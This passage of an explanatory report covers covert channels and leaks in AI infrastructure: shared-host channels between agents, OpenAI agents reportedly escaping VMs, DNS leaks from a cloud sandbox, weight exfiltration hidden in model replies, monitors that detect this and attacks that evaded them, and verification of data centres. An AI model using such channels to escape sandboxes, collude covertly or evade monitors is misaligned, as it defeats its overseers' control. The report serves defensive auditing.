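| Processor cache | The microVMs ran on the same chip | A separate host for each agent |
| Storage | The agents' data was on the same storage system | Separate drives |
| Processor time | The agents' work ran in one execution container | Processor cores reserved for each agent |
| Store of TLS certificates, the files with which websites prove their identity | The agents used the same offline copy of the web | A separate store for each agent |

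Storage and processor time are both forms of machine load, the last channel on Lampson's 1973 list. The certificate store resembles the package cache in the earlier example, and an auditor who looked only at the hardware would miss it. Agents on different hosts could also share such a store, so putting them on separate machines wouldn't necessarily close the channel.

In most of these tests, OpenAI told the agents which channel to use or gave them a protocol. An auditor testing whether a resource leaks should give this kind of help, for the same reason that bandwidth estimates assume the best possible code. But such tests don't show that an agent would look for a channel on its own or find one without help. They also don't show that the agents wanted to communicate, because they were instructed to.

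Most of the channels were also slow and hard for the models to exploit, but even a slow channel can spoil an evaluation. The answers to 100 four-option multiple-choice questions come to only 200 bits, which could leak in 200 seconds at 1 bit per second.

The cache channel also needs a program that deliberately sends data. This could be one of a company's own agents, or an agent that an attacker has hijacked through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page or document the agent reads. The hijacked agent could then pass data to another program on the same machine.

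### What OpenAI changed

The agents also found ways to escape their virtual machines by combining several software bugs. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, OpenAI contributed security fixes to the Linux kernel and to several open-source programs that isolate workloads, including gVisor and Kata Containers.

Patches of this kind stop break-ins but don't give each microVM its own processor cache. To address communication between agents, OpenAI reportedly introduced new systems to detect covert channels, and Engadget mentions added checks for models trying to collaborate. Detection may work better against agents than against an ordinary hidden program, because the operator can often read an agent's plans and commands as well as observe the hardware. Detection still leaves the channel open, so its value depends on how much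 an agent can send before somebody stops it.

OpenAI said that its monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass its security. That claim can cover only the attempts the company knows about, and OpenAI expects stronger models to find new weaknesses. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, the company said more narrowly that agents in the internet tests found no route out that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) adds that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes.

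OpenAI has since made large-scale tests of this kind part of its **safety cases**, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It uses them to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. It has also reserved computing capacity for continuous testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls for sandboxing models during research, and for alignment tests and close monitoring once a model is in use inside the company.

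For a safety case, the people who approve a training run need to know whether agents found a channel, the channel's rate, the asset at risk, and how much help the agents had. If the agents fail despite having the source code and a description of the channel, that is stronger evidence than if they fail without either.

### Keeping workloads on separate machines

An operator can end most of this sharing by giving each project its own hosts. This requires extra hosts if the projects leave theirs partly empty. Suppose a host has room for 100 sandboxes and 40 projects need 30 sandboxes each. The projects would fit on 12 shared hosts but would need 40 dedicated ones. If each project needed 1,000 sandboxes, it would fill 10 hosts by itself, and separating the projects would require no extra hosts.

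A company that rents virtual machines may not know which other customers share the same physical host. Cloud providers also rent out whole hosts, usually at a higher price than a small virtual machine.

Where projects have to share a host, the operator can switch off some of the sharing:

- Keep the two threads of a core within one project, so that programs from different projects never share the core's own caches. This usually costs less than switching off SMT, because a core sits partly idle only when its project has no second program to run.
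- Reserve cores for each project, so that projects don't compete for processor time. The reserved cores are idle whenever their project is.
- Stop the host from merging identical memory pages. A hundred sandboxes that each hold the same half-gigabyte of system software would then need about 50 gigabytes more memory.

These measures leave the last-level cache and the path to memory shared. Time protection can divide that cache, but to handle programs that deliberately signal each other, its designers had to assume that only one project runs at a time.

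The operator protects confidential projects by putting each project's sandboxes together. But when several agents attempt the same task and their attempts need to stay independent, the operator has to put them on different hosts.

With enough tasks, an operator can keep agents working on the same task on separate machines without adding hosts. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks with 50 attempts at each, and its 5,000 agents fill 50 hosts. Each host can then run one attempt at every task. The operator also has to clear caches and disks before a later attempt uses the same host, or an earlier one could leave a message behind.

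Random placement isn't a good substitute. A given pair of agents would have only about a 2% chance of sharing a host, but 50 attempts at one task form 1,225 pairs, so about 24 pairs would share a host.

The two rules conflict when a confidential project has only one task. Fifty attempts at that task would fill half a host if they could share it. But if no other project may use the same machines and no two attempts may share one, the operator needs 50 hosts, each running one sandbox.

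## How much can leave through outlets that must stay open?

A sandbox on a dedicated host shares no processor cache with other workloads, but it still has to fetch packages, write logs and return results. The operator can't close these outlets without stopping the work. An auditor can list them, calculate the most data each could carry, and suggest ways to reduce that amount.

### The egress inventory

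An egress inventory lists every outlet through which data may leave an environment, who can read that data, and how much choice the sender has. If the sender can choose among *N* messages that a reader can tell apart, each message carries at most log₂ *N* bits, not counting its timing. The table applies this to an invented AI environment.

| Outlet | Why it stays open | What the sender can choose | Most it can carry |
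|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Programs need the addresses of other services | One of 1,000 permitted names | 10 bits a lookup |
| Package proxy | Code depends on outside libraries | One of 10,000 permitted packages | 13.3 bits a request |
| Logs | Staff need to trace faults | One of 16 event codes | 4 bits an entry |
| Metrics | Staff need to see the load | A figure with 100 possible values, once a minute | 6.6 bits a minute |
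| Retained activations | Researchers examine how the model works | 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each | 16,384 bits a record |
| The model's replies | Customers need them | One of 200,000 tokens at each position | 17.6 bits a token |

The figures are small because of the restrictions. If the resolver forwards arbitrary names, a name can carry as much data as its length allows. A log entry with 200 characters of free text can carry up to 1,600 bits instead of 4. An operator can also answer lookups and package requests entirely from local copies, so nobody outside receives them.

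Some operators save a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its answer, for reviewers outside the restricted environment. These are easy to overlook as a leak because they look like measurements. In *Your Model Is Leaking*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that compromised serving software could hide 3.4 to 3.9 bits in a small model's activations each time, and that the defences they tested afterwards didn't reliably remove the hidden bits. They recommend controlling which software can access the model's internal state.

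At 3.9 bits a record, a million records would carry less than half a megabyte, which is too little to steal a model's weights but enough for about 15,000 cryptographic keys. The 3.9 bits is a lower bound on what a record can carry, and the upper bound is the record's size.

### What a permitted service can reach

An inventory that covers only the sandbox's own connections is incomplete. If the sandbox can call a service and influence what that service sends, it can also reach the service's recipients. For example, a log collector may forward entries to an outside monitoring company, and a package proxy may contact suppliers on the internet. The auditor has to follow these connections until no new destinations appear, as one does with indirect references in the shared resource matrix.

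Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a code interpreter for AI agents with an isolated setting called Sandbox mode. In March 2026, researchers at Phantom Labs reported that code in this mode could still look up internet domain names. These lookups were enough to get commands in and data out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*. The environment still showed network access as disabled while this happened.

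AWS considered the lookups intended behaviour and didn't issue a patch, but it changed its documentation to explain that Sandbox mode allows limited external access, including name lookups. A customer who had relied on the setting's name would have omitted this outlet from the inventory. An auditor should test each outlet from inside the sandbox.

The damage also depended on what the interpreter was allowed to read. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could include full access to the customer's stored secrets and read access to every storage bucket in the account. A narrower role would have exposed much less data through the same outlet. One security specialist advised customers with critical data to move their interpreters to a mode that uses their own private network. This helps only if they also restrict lookups on that network.

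The OpenAI incidents described earlier, in an evaluation in July and a training run in September, also began in environments that were supposed to be isolated.

### Upload limits

The model's replies are the hardest outlet to restrict. An attacker who controls an inference server, the machine that holds the weights and runs the model, can hide pieces of the weights in replies to an accomplice who is a customer.

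An **upload limit** caps the total data that may leave, much like the rate limit on the isolated enclaves described earlier. Anthropic uses such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). But the limit can't be lower than what customers need, and a large service might send a terabyte of text a day.

If 1,000 servers share that traffic equally and each is limited to a gigabyte a day, an attacker who controls one server needs 2.7 years to send a terabyte of weights, while an attacker who controls all of them needs about a day. Per-server limits therefore help when an attacker breaks into one server, but not much when the attacker exploits a flaw in software that every server runs.

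The text can't carry quite as much hidden data as its size suggests. A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens can convey at most log₂ 200,000 = 17.6 bits with each one, so the transfer needs

*8 × 10¹² / 17.6 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹¹ tokens*.

At four characters a token, this is about 1.8 terabytes of text, or just under two days' traffic.

The server would have to send random tokens to reach that rate, and even a simple filter would detect the gibberish. Plausible text can hide only about as many bits per token as there are bits of uncertainty about the model's next token. If this averages one bit per token, the transfer takes 32 days. A filter that checks whether text looks natural can't stop this slower leak.

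### Recomputing the replies

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would have written each reply. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software picks one at random, favoring higher scores. The software generates the randomness from a **seed**, a number that determines a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. In one common method, the software adds one of these numbers to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed can repeat the choice.

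The repetition isn't perfect. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the type of processor or the number of requests in a batch. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model outputs.

Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and arranged the replies as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, the figure was 99.8%. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper, concludes that a shared seed leaves a provider with almost no freedom in what it sends.

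The check works as follows:

1. A gateway between the servers and the customers logs every prompt, reply and seed, along with the version of the model and code.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records.
3. It puts each prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model. At every position, it calculates which token should have come next, given the tokens actually sent.
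4. It estimates how likely it is that ordinary rounding differences would have produced the token that was sent, and flags the token if this is too unlikely.

Suppose the totals for the next word are 7.31 for "sat", 7.30 for "lay" and 3.10 for "flew". Rounding could explain why the server sent "lay", but almost certainly not why it sent "flew", even though the sentence might read perfectly well with "flew".

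The third step uses the tokens actually sent because otherwise one different word would change everything after it. The verifier can also process the whole reply at once, which typically has 3 to 10 times the throughput of generating it one token at a time.

Auditors can check a small sample of replies if the attacker hides data in many of them. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. If only one reply in a million contains hidden data, auditors need to sample 4.6 million for a 99% chance of including one, but the attacker also sends data 10,000 times more slowly than one who uses 1% of replies.

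### How much room is left

The attacker can still choose among the tokens that the verifier would accept. If *Aₜ* is the set of acceptable tokens at position *t*, a reply can carry at most

*Σ log₂ |Aₜ|* bits,

where *|Aₜ|* is the number of tokens in the set and the sum runs over all positions. A position with one acceptable token contributes nothing. If 98 positions out of 100 have one acceptable token and two positions have two, the limit is 2 bits per 100 tokens. It applies however clever the code is, so the operator doesn't have to guess the attacker's method.

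In practice, the verifier's estimates are imperfect. About 0.1% of honestly generated tokens from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B model got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, which ranks the token by the model's scores before the random numbers are added. A token is "safe" if rounding could explain it. Otherwise, it is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" if it doesn't. With a cutoff of eight, they count a suspicious token as carrying at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

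They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that less than 0.5% of the maximum information could still leave, which would slow a theft by more than 200 times. 0.5% of 17.6 bits is 0.088 bits a token. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 9 × 10¹³ tokens, or a year instead of two days. The method was slightly less effective with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

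The comparison with random tokens makes the slowdown look larger than it may be in practice. A limit of 0.088 bits per token slows an attacker who already hides one bit per token in plausible text by a factor of only about 11. But 0.088 is an upper bound, and a real attacker would probably achieve less.

The paper gives two different rates for false alarms, which are honest tokens that the verifier flags as dangerous. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. The charts show the rate in per cent, so 0.01% is probably the intended figure. An honest reply of 500 tokens has a 5% chance of containing at least one false alarm if the rate is 0.01%, and a 99% chance if it is 1%.

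One passage also gives the slowdown as at least 100 times instead of 200. The paper's original title used the word "prevent" where the current one uses "detect". "Detect" is more accurate, because the check finds hidden messages but stops them only if the operator holds each reply until it passes.

A tighter limit applies if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of positions have more than one acceptable token, usually two, which gives roughly 0.02 bits a token. This requires a seed longer than the reply, randomness that depends on the tokens already sent, and too little time for the server to search for convenient replies. (The paper also states a bound that is meant to be stronger, but with the same values the printed formula gives 0.86 bits a token. An auditor shouldn't use it without correcting it.)

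### Raising an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues leave it to the operator to decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) chose to test the simplest rule, an alarm at the first token flagged as dangerous. Warr is also an author of the earlier paper. For every model, the rule raised a false alarm within 250 replies on at least 98% of honest reply streams.

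It also missed an attack in which a server that couldn't see the seed hid data by choosing among the model's highest-scoring tokens. The verifier therefore labeled the server's tokens suspicious but never dangerous. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the estimated rate was 0.12 bits per token, above the claimed limit of 0.088, so the limit holds only if the operator also acts on suspicious tokens. Otherwise, the server could send a suspicious token at every position and convey up to 3 bits per token, 34 times the limit.

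Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a monitor that accumulates evidence over many replies. It looks for replies in which the server sent the wrong token even though the right one was clearly ahead, since rounding seldom causes this. Trusted replies show how often it happens in honest traffic. The monitor then starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

*1 + λ(A − q)*.

*A* is 1 if the reply contains such a token and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and *λ* sets how much each reply changes the score. If *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5, a reply with such a token multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other reply halves it. If 10% of honest replies contain such a token, these factors average 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1 in honest traffic, so the score doesn't tend to grow.

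A score of this kind has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs, so the researchers set the alarm there. They allowed another 0.5% for the possibility that the honest rate was higher than estimated, which makes the chance of any false alarm at most 1%. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "clearly ahead".

In every test, it detected the server without access to the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and it raised no false alarms. A server with access to the seed is harder to detect because it can restrict its changes to near-ties. The table shows the highest rate tested for each model.

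| Model | Honest tokens that differ when recomputed | Hidden data, bits a token | Attacks detected within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |

The attack was easier to hide on the two models that produced more mismatches on their own. Both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model, and a small rounding difference may change which parts. Four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. The percentages in the last column come from reshuffling one set of 250 replies per setting, so they are weak evidence of how results would vary in other deployments.

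At 0.030 bits a token, the 250 undetected replies could have carried about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit keys. Stealing a terabyte of weights at that rate would take nearly three years if a service sent out a terabyte a day and every reply carried stolen data. But 250 replies are a tiny fraction of the number such a theft would need, and a longer test might have detected it.

Calibrating on more trusted replies would also help. The researchers used 125 to estimate the honest rates. If none of them triggered a particular test, the method would still set *q* at 5.6%, so an attacker could trigger that test in 5% of replies without the test's score tending to grow. With 12,500 trusted replies and still no triggers, *q* would be 0.06%.

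The accomplice in these experiments also needed the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens, which some services return with each reply. Withholding these probabilities blocks the experiments' decoding method, but an attacker could switch to a slower code that needs only the text.

### Smaller weights

All these times assume that the attacker sends the full terabyte. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker could first compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, reducing a theft from months to days. Compression doesn't change how many bits each token can carry.

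The figures in the table are for the service that sends a terabyte of text a day. The last column applies Brown and colleagues' simple model of detection, in which the operator has a fixed chance each day, here 1%, of discovering the theft by other means.

| Weights sent | Time at 17.6 bits a token | Time at 0.088 bits a token | Chance of finishing undetected at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
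| 1 terabyte | 1.8 days | 364 days | 3% |
| 16 times smaller | 2.7 hours | 23 days | 80% |
| 100 times smaller | 26 minutes | 3.6 days | 96% |

Verification still slows the theft by the same factor, but the apparent one-year delay shrinks to about three weeks or less. An operator should therefore base upload limits on the smallest useful copy of the weights.

Only the factor of 16 comes from a test of a working model, and that model had just 1.5 billion parameters. The larger factors are extrapolations, based partly on evidence that bigger models may be easier to compress. The factor of 16 is relative to weights stored at 16 bits per parameter. If the terabyte file already uses 4 bits per parameter, compressing it to the same final size per parameter makes it only about 4 times smaller, and the theft takes three months.

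### What verification takes on trust

The verifier can check only what the log contains. A compromised server could log the reply the model should have written and send the customer a different one. The gateway therefore has to write the log from the data it forwards, and the attacker must not control the gateway. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing cryptographic fingerprints of the records on several independent systems, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them to hide a change to a record. They would also block any outgoing message that doesn't answer a logged request. The log still covers only traffic that passes through the gateway, so the operator also has to monitor every other link out of the data centre.

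The verification server needs its own trustworthy hardware and software. If it runs the same compromised code as the inference servers, it may approve whatever they send. It doesn't have to be fast, so the operator can use simpler code, separate administrators, and processors that protect a program from the rest of the machine.

This server also holds a copy of the weights, so it is another possible source of leaks, but its output can be very small. If it checks 10,000 replies a day and reports a pass-or-fail verdict on each, it can leak up to 10,000 bits a day. Reporting only the daily number of failures lowers that limit to log₂ 10,001, or about 13.3 bits a day.

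A cryptographic proof could remove the need for a checker that holds the weights. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the server commits to its calculation and proves randomly chosen parts of it. One run of Llama-2-70B took about 13.9 hours to compute and prove, which is far too slow for a chat service. An ordinary processor then checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. The proof covered 5 of 163 parts, so if one part had been altered, a uniformly random choice would include it only about 3% of the time.

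The attacker must not be able to predict which replies the verifier will check, or it could hide data in the others. It must not be able to influence the seeds either. A server that can try 16 seeds and send whichever reply it prefers can convey up to 4 bits per reply, even though every token passes the check. The operator can prevent this by generating the seeds outside the server and by limiting and logging retries. Rinberg and colleagues let customers choose seeds in one part of their paper but not in another, and it is safer not to let them.

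The limit also assumes that the server has no side channels. If the server can signal one bit per token by sending each token slightly early or late, it leaks about 11 times the 0.088 bits allowed through its choice of words. The gateway should therefore release tokens at a steady pace and pad their sizes, with the methods described earlier for chat traffic. Some forms of speculative decoding also let the server leak more, because they accept any sufficiently likely token and so give it more choices. The tests covered only ordinary decoding.

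Finally, the check detects interference with the model's output, but not hidden messages the model writes itself. If an AI agent hides a secret in the wording of a report, the trusted copy will produce the same wording from the same prompt and seed, so the report will pass. Limiting what the agent can read would reduce what it could hide in its reports.

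## Can a data centre be audited when its operator is not trusted?

In the audits described so far, the operator wants to find the leaks. An operator may not want this if rival governments agree on limits to AI, such as running only models that have passed certain safety tests. Each government would then want evidence that the other uses its data centres only for the work it has declared. The party operating a data centre, called the **prover**, would have to supply this evidence, and the **verifier** would check it.

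This reverses the usual audit, because the suspected sender is now the data centre's operator (the prover). The prover chooses the chips, wiring and staff, and can put a receiver anywhere outside. A dishonest prover wants to get instructions for undeclared work into the data centre and the results out without the verifier noticing. It doesn't need to steal the weights, because it already owns them. The verifier is also a suspect, because its equipment inside the building could leak the prover's weights, code and customer data. The parties therefore have to look for channels in both directions, and neither trusts the other's chips.

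Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's task into four parts: confirming that declared work was done as claimed, that it meets the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Leakage channels matter most for the third part.

### The covert adversary

The proposals assume a **covert adversary**, who cheats only if unlikely to be caught. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary is deterred when

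*chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain*.

If a government would lose 20 times as much by being caught cheating as it hoped to gain, a detection chance above 5% is enough to deter it. The prover loses if it is caught once, whereas in ordinary security it is the defender who may lose the secret through one mistake. With a 1% chance of detection per attempt, a prover that makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of being caught.

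However, the attempts may not be independent. Cankaya points out that a government can rehearse an attack on a copy of the equipment and use it only once it works reliably.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. A record could fail a check because of cheating, a faulty memory chip or a software bug. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even one false alarm per million workloads would produce false alarms daily. A prover could then dismiss a genuine alarm as a malfunction. The parties would need to agree in advance how an investigation proceeds and how it ends.

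### Committing the prover to a record

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to record all the traffic without showing it to the verifier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the design in April 2026. It works as follows:

1. Every data link between the accelerators and the outside world passes through a gateway. The gateway would normally sit just inside the point where the data centre removes the internet encryption.
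2. The gateway replaces parts of each packet that the prover could use for signalling, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
3. A **network tap**, a device that copies traffic, passes the contents of each group of packets to a processor that computes a **hash**. This is a short fingerprint, here 256 bits long, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint.
4. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps the original data.
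5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them. The prover sends the data to an isolated checking facility, which confirms that they match the hashes and repeats the computation.

The hashes commit the prover to the data that passed through the gateway, because any later change to that data would produce a different hash. If enough randomly chosen records pass inspection, the verifier can argue that the declared work accounts for the chips' time and leaves too little for other work.

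Storing the replies is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and allow 200 bytes per token for the surrounding formatting. A year of replies then fills 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to hold them cost about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

The hashes could leak the prover's data. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message. They assume that about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow any given token, which gives 10³⁰ possible ten-token messages. A chip that tries 200 trillion hashes a second would need about 160 million years to try them all.

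Real text is much more predictable than this. If it has about one bit of uncertainty per character, ten tokens of four characters each have around 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) likely versions, and the same chip could try them all in well under a second. Unpredictable details in the message, such as an exact time, would make guessing harder. The researchers' other suggestion, one hash for every 100 packets, is safer.

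### What hashes cannot check

A hash covers the contents of the packets, but the prover can also signal through their headers, timing and physical properties. For example, when a data centre opens a connection, it typically picks one of 28,232 port numbers, and that choice can convey nearly 15 bits. The gateway therefore overwrites such fields with random numbers.

A party that chose those numbers alone could use them to signal, so both parties contribute. Each commits to a secret string of bits, and then both reveal their strings. The gateway combines the strings by writing 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. If either party chose its string at random, the result is random and neither party can control it.

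The parties check the gateway with passive splitters, which are fused glass fibres that send some of the light each way. The splitters contain no processor that could be compromised. The prover uses one splitter to see exactly what the verifier receives, and recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else has been sent. The hash processor could still signal through timing or brightness, so the prover's equipment receives the hashes and resends them on a schedule. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the prover hasn't changed them.

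Re-sending a signal also removes anything hidden in the properties of the original light. But a fixed schedule alone doesn't close the timing channel. On a fast link, the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window could carry 19 bits, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more, since even ten packets have 3.6 million possible orders. The gateway would therefore send a fixed number of packets per connection in a fixed order. The prover could then signal only by opening and closing connections, which should be much slower.

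Faked hardware failures are another channel. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day among 200,000 accelerators. If each failure cuts off a reply of up to 8,000 tokens, the choice of where to stop can convey up to 13 bits, which adds up to about 1,250 bits a day. That is far too little to smuggle out a model, but ten bits are enough to report which of a thousand designs performed best in a secret test.

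The model's replies are by far the largest remaining channel. The researchers assume that 0.1 bits per token can still leak despite the recomputation check described earlier. For 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would total 40 million bits a second, enough to send a terabyte in 2.3 days. A hidden token takes 16 to 32 bits, so the prover could smuggle out one for every 160 to 320 tokens that customers receive.

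*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a way to narrow this channel. It shows that the apparently random rounding differences are predictable, and that software can reproduce them by simulating the chip. If this works across a whole service, the verifier could accept just one token at each position. The prover would have to log details such as how it batched the requests and which software versions it used. It would also have to follow strict rules for these choices, because otherwise it could try several arrangements and send whichever reply suited it.

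The gateway doesn't limit what goes in. Customers' prompts can say anything, so the prover can hide instructions in them.

### Taps inside the building

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya compares taps on a data centre's outside links with taps on the links between its machines. The outside links carry much less data. A group of 256 accelerators serving a language model sends out less than one gigabit a second. Even with a hundred times that traffic, the tap equipment for a 200,000-accelerator site would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the cost of the $9.3 billion data centre used for comparison.

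Internal taps could detect hidden work even if its results leave by an unknown route. Their estimated cost is 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's cost, depending on the links. Recording everything is impractical, because one group of 256 accelerators can exchange about 200 terabits a second with other groups. Cankaya would put a splitter on every fibre and connect the recorder to one splitter at a time, chosen at random. If the recorder has a 0.01% chance of recording each transfer, it has about a 95% chance of recording at least one from a hidden job that makes 30,000 transfers.

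This works only if the data travels through fibre and the checking facility can read it. Accelerators in the same rack often communicate over copper, which passive splitters can't tap. Cankaya expects that a single rack of a planned Nvidia system with 576 accelerators could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026. Some chips can also encrypt their links with keys that even the operator can't obtain, so the prover couldn't decrypt the record later.

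### Channels that bypass the taps

A prover could avoid the taps by sending signals through the walls, wiring or pipes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes. The costs in the table are for a unit of eight racks.

| Channel | Reported rate and distance | Proposed retrofit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300,000 bits a second at point-blank range, and 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete | Steel enclosure, jammer and receiver | $310–445 for the raw steel. The electronics may be a main cost |
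| Power lines | 1,000 bits a second using software alone, and millions with a hidden modem | Filters and added noise | Filters are probably the largest item |
| Light in fibre | Millions of bits a second expected, potentially over kilometres | Verifier's equipment receives and re-sends all light at the boundary | A few transceivers at hundreds of dollars each, or hundreds of them for training |
| Sound in air | 800,000 bits a second at 0.7 m, and 180,000 at 6 m | Enclosure, metal sheets between racks, noise and microphones | Partly shared with the radio defences |
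| Sound in solids | 17 million bits a second through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps between racks and vibration isolation below | Part of the total below |
| Cooling water | 4 million bits a second by sound through layers of steel and water | Let the water fall through air into a clear tank | Part of the total below |
| Magnetic fields | 40 bits a second at 1.5 m through a metal cage | None, as the channel is slow | None |
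| Heat | Slow, because the signal can change only at low frequencies | None | None |

MIRI estimates the total cost at $35,000 to $150,000 per unit, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks, excluding guards and inspections. Re-sending all the light between units used for training would by itself cost several per cent of that price.

The fastest acoustic results used special transducers, some pressed onto clean, flat metal with gel, so the prover would have to hide such devices in the servers. The radio result used only ordinary memory chips, so MIRI would start with radio and power lines, where the prover may need no hidden hardware. Threat estimates are still unsettled. Cankaya, in a study of taps last updated only a month before the survey, put the fastest memory-chip signal at about 1,000 bits a second at 3 metres and considered the physical channels negligible with basic defences.

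### Drowning the signal in noise

The survey doesn't try to stop every bit. It aims for a few thousand bits a second at most, using the Shannon–Hartley formula

*C = B log₂(1 + S/N)*.

*C* is the capacity, *B* the bandwidth in hertz, *S* the signal power and *N* the noise power. Enclosures lower *S* and jammers raise *N*. Limiting a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits a second requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but a rack enclosure needs openings for air, power and fibre.

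The prover can't exceed the capacity in this formula by averaging out the added noise, because the formula already allows for the best possible code. Averaging did make noise a weak defence for the name lookups discussed earlier. The verifier knows what noise it is adding and can subtract it, so its sensors can pick up a signal that the prover's receiver can't.

Filters alone aren't enough to stop leaks through power lines, because a filter has to pass the mains current and commercial models often pass everything up to several kilohertz. With a 10-kilohertz band and a signal 100 times stronger than the noise, one cable can carry about 67,000 bits a second, and the 64 cables of a unit can carry 4.3 million. MIRI expects added noise to reduce the rate to tens of bits a second per cable.

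A limit per unit can still be too high for a whole site. One unit leaking 5,000 bits a second would take three and a half years to leak a model of 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each. But 100,000 accelerators fill about 174 units, and if each unit leaked a different part of the model at that rate, the transfer would take about a week. The signals would also have to get out of the building, so the site needs its own limit, measured at the outer wall.

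### Are retrofits enough?

The case for retrofits is strongest for recording traffic. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of tapping devices, and researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers and timing on fast links. Governments could add taps to existing data centres without waiting for new chips. But nobody has built the complete gateway. The designers' Python simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while their example data centre needs about 320 billion. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, and say specialists should then try to break it.

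Physical security is harder to establish because it depends on inspections. If a fraction *p* of racks contains a hidden transmitter and inspectors take apart *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*,

provided that they never overlook a transmitter. With ten racks, the chance is 65% if one rack in ten is altered, but less than 10% if one in a hundred is. Raising the second figure to 95% would take 299 racks, worth about $1.2 billion at MIRI's price of $4 million each. Inspectors could take apart only the likeliest components, which would cost less. MIRI isn't sure whether destructive inspection favours the inspector or the cheat.

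Inspectors also need access that a prover can reasonably refuse. A server taken to a foreign laboratory might still contain weights or customers' conversations. The prover would want to erase it first, which could also erase evidence of undeclared work. Cankaya suggests that the prover could require inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

Checking the recorded data raises a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and, according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

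In his working paper, he tries to avoid the need for such trust. The checking facility would be inside the prover's building, cut off from other networks, and contain at least three computer systems from different suppliers. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each trust one of them. Each system repeats the sampled computation, and a verdict leaves the facility only if they all agree. The verifier's system could still leak one bit by causing a disagreement on purpose, so the parties would set a limit on how often that may happen. The arrangement also fails if the systems share a flaw that one party knows about.

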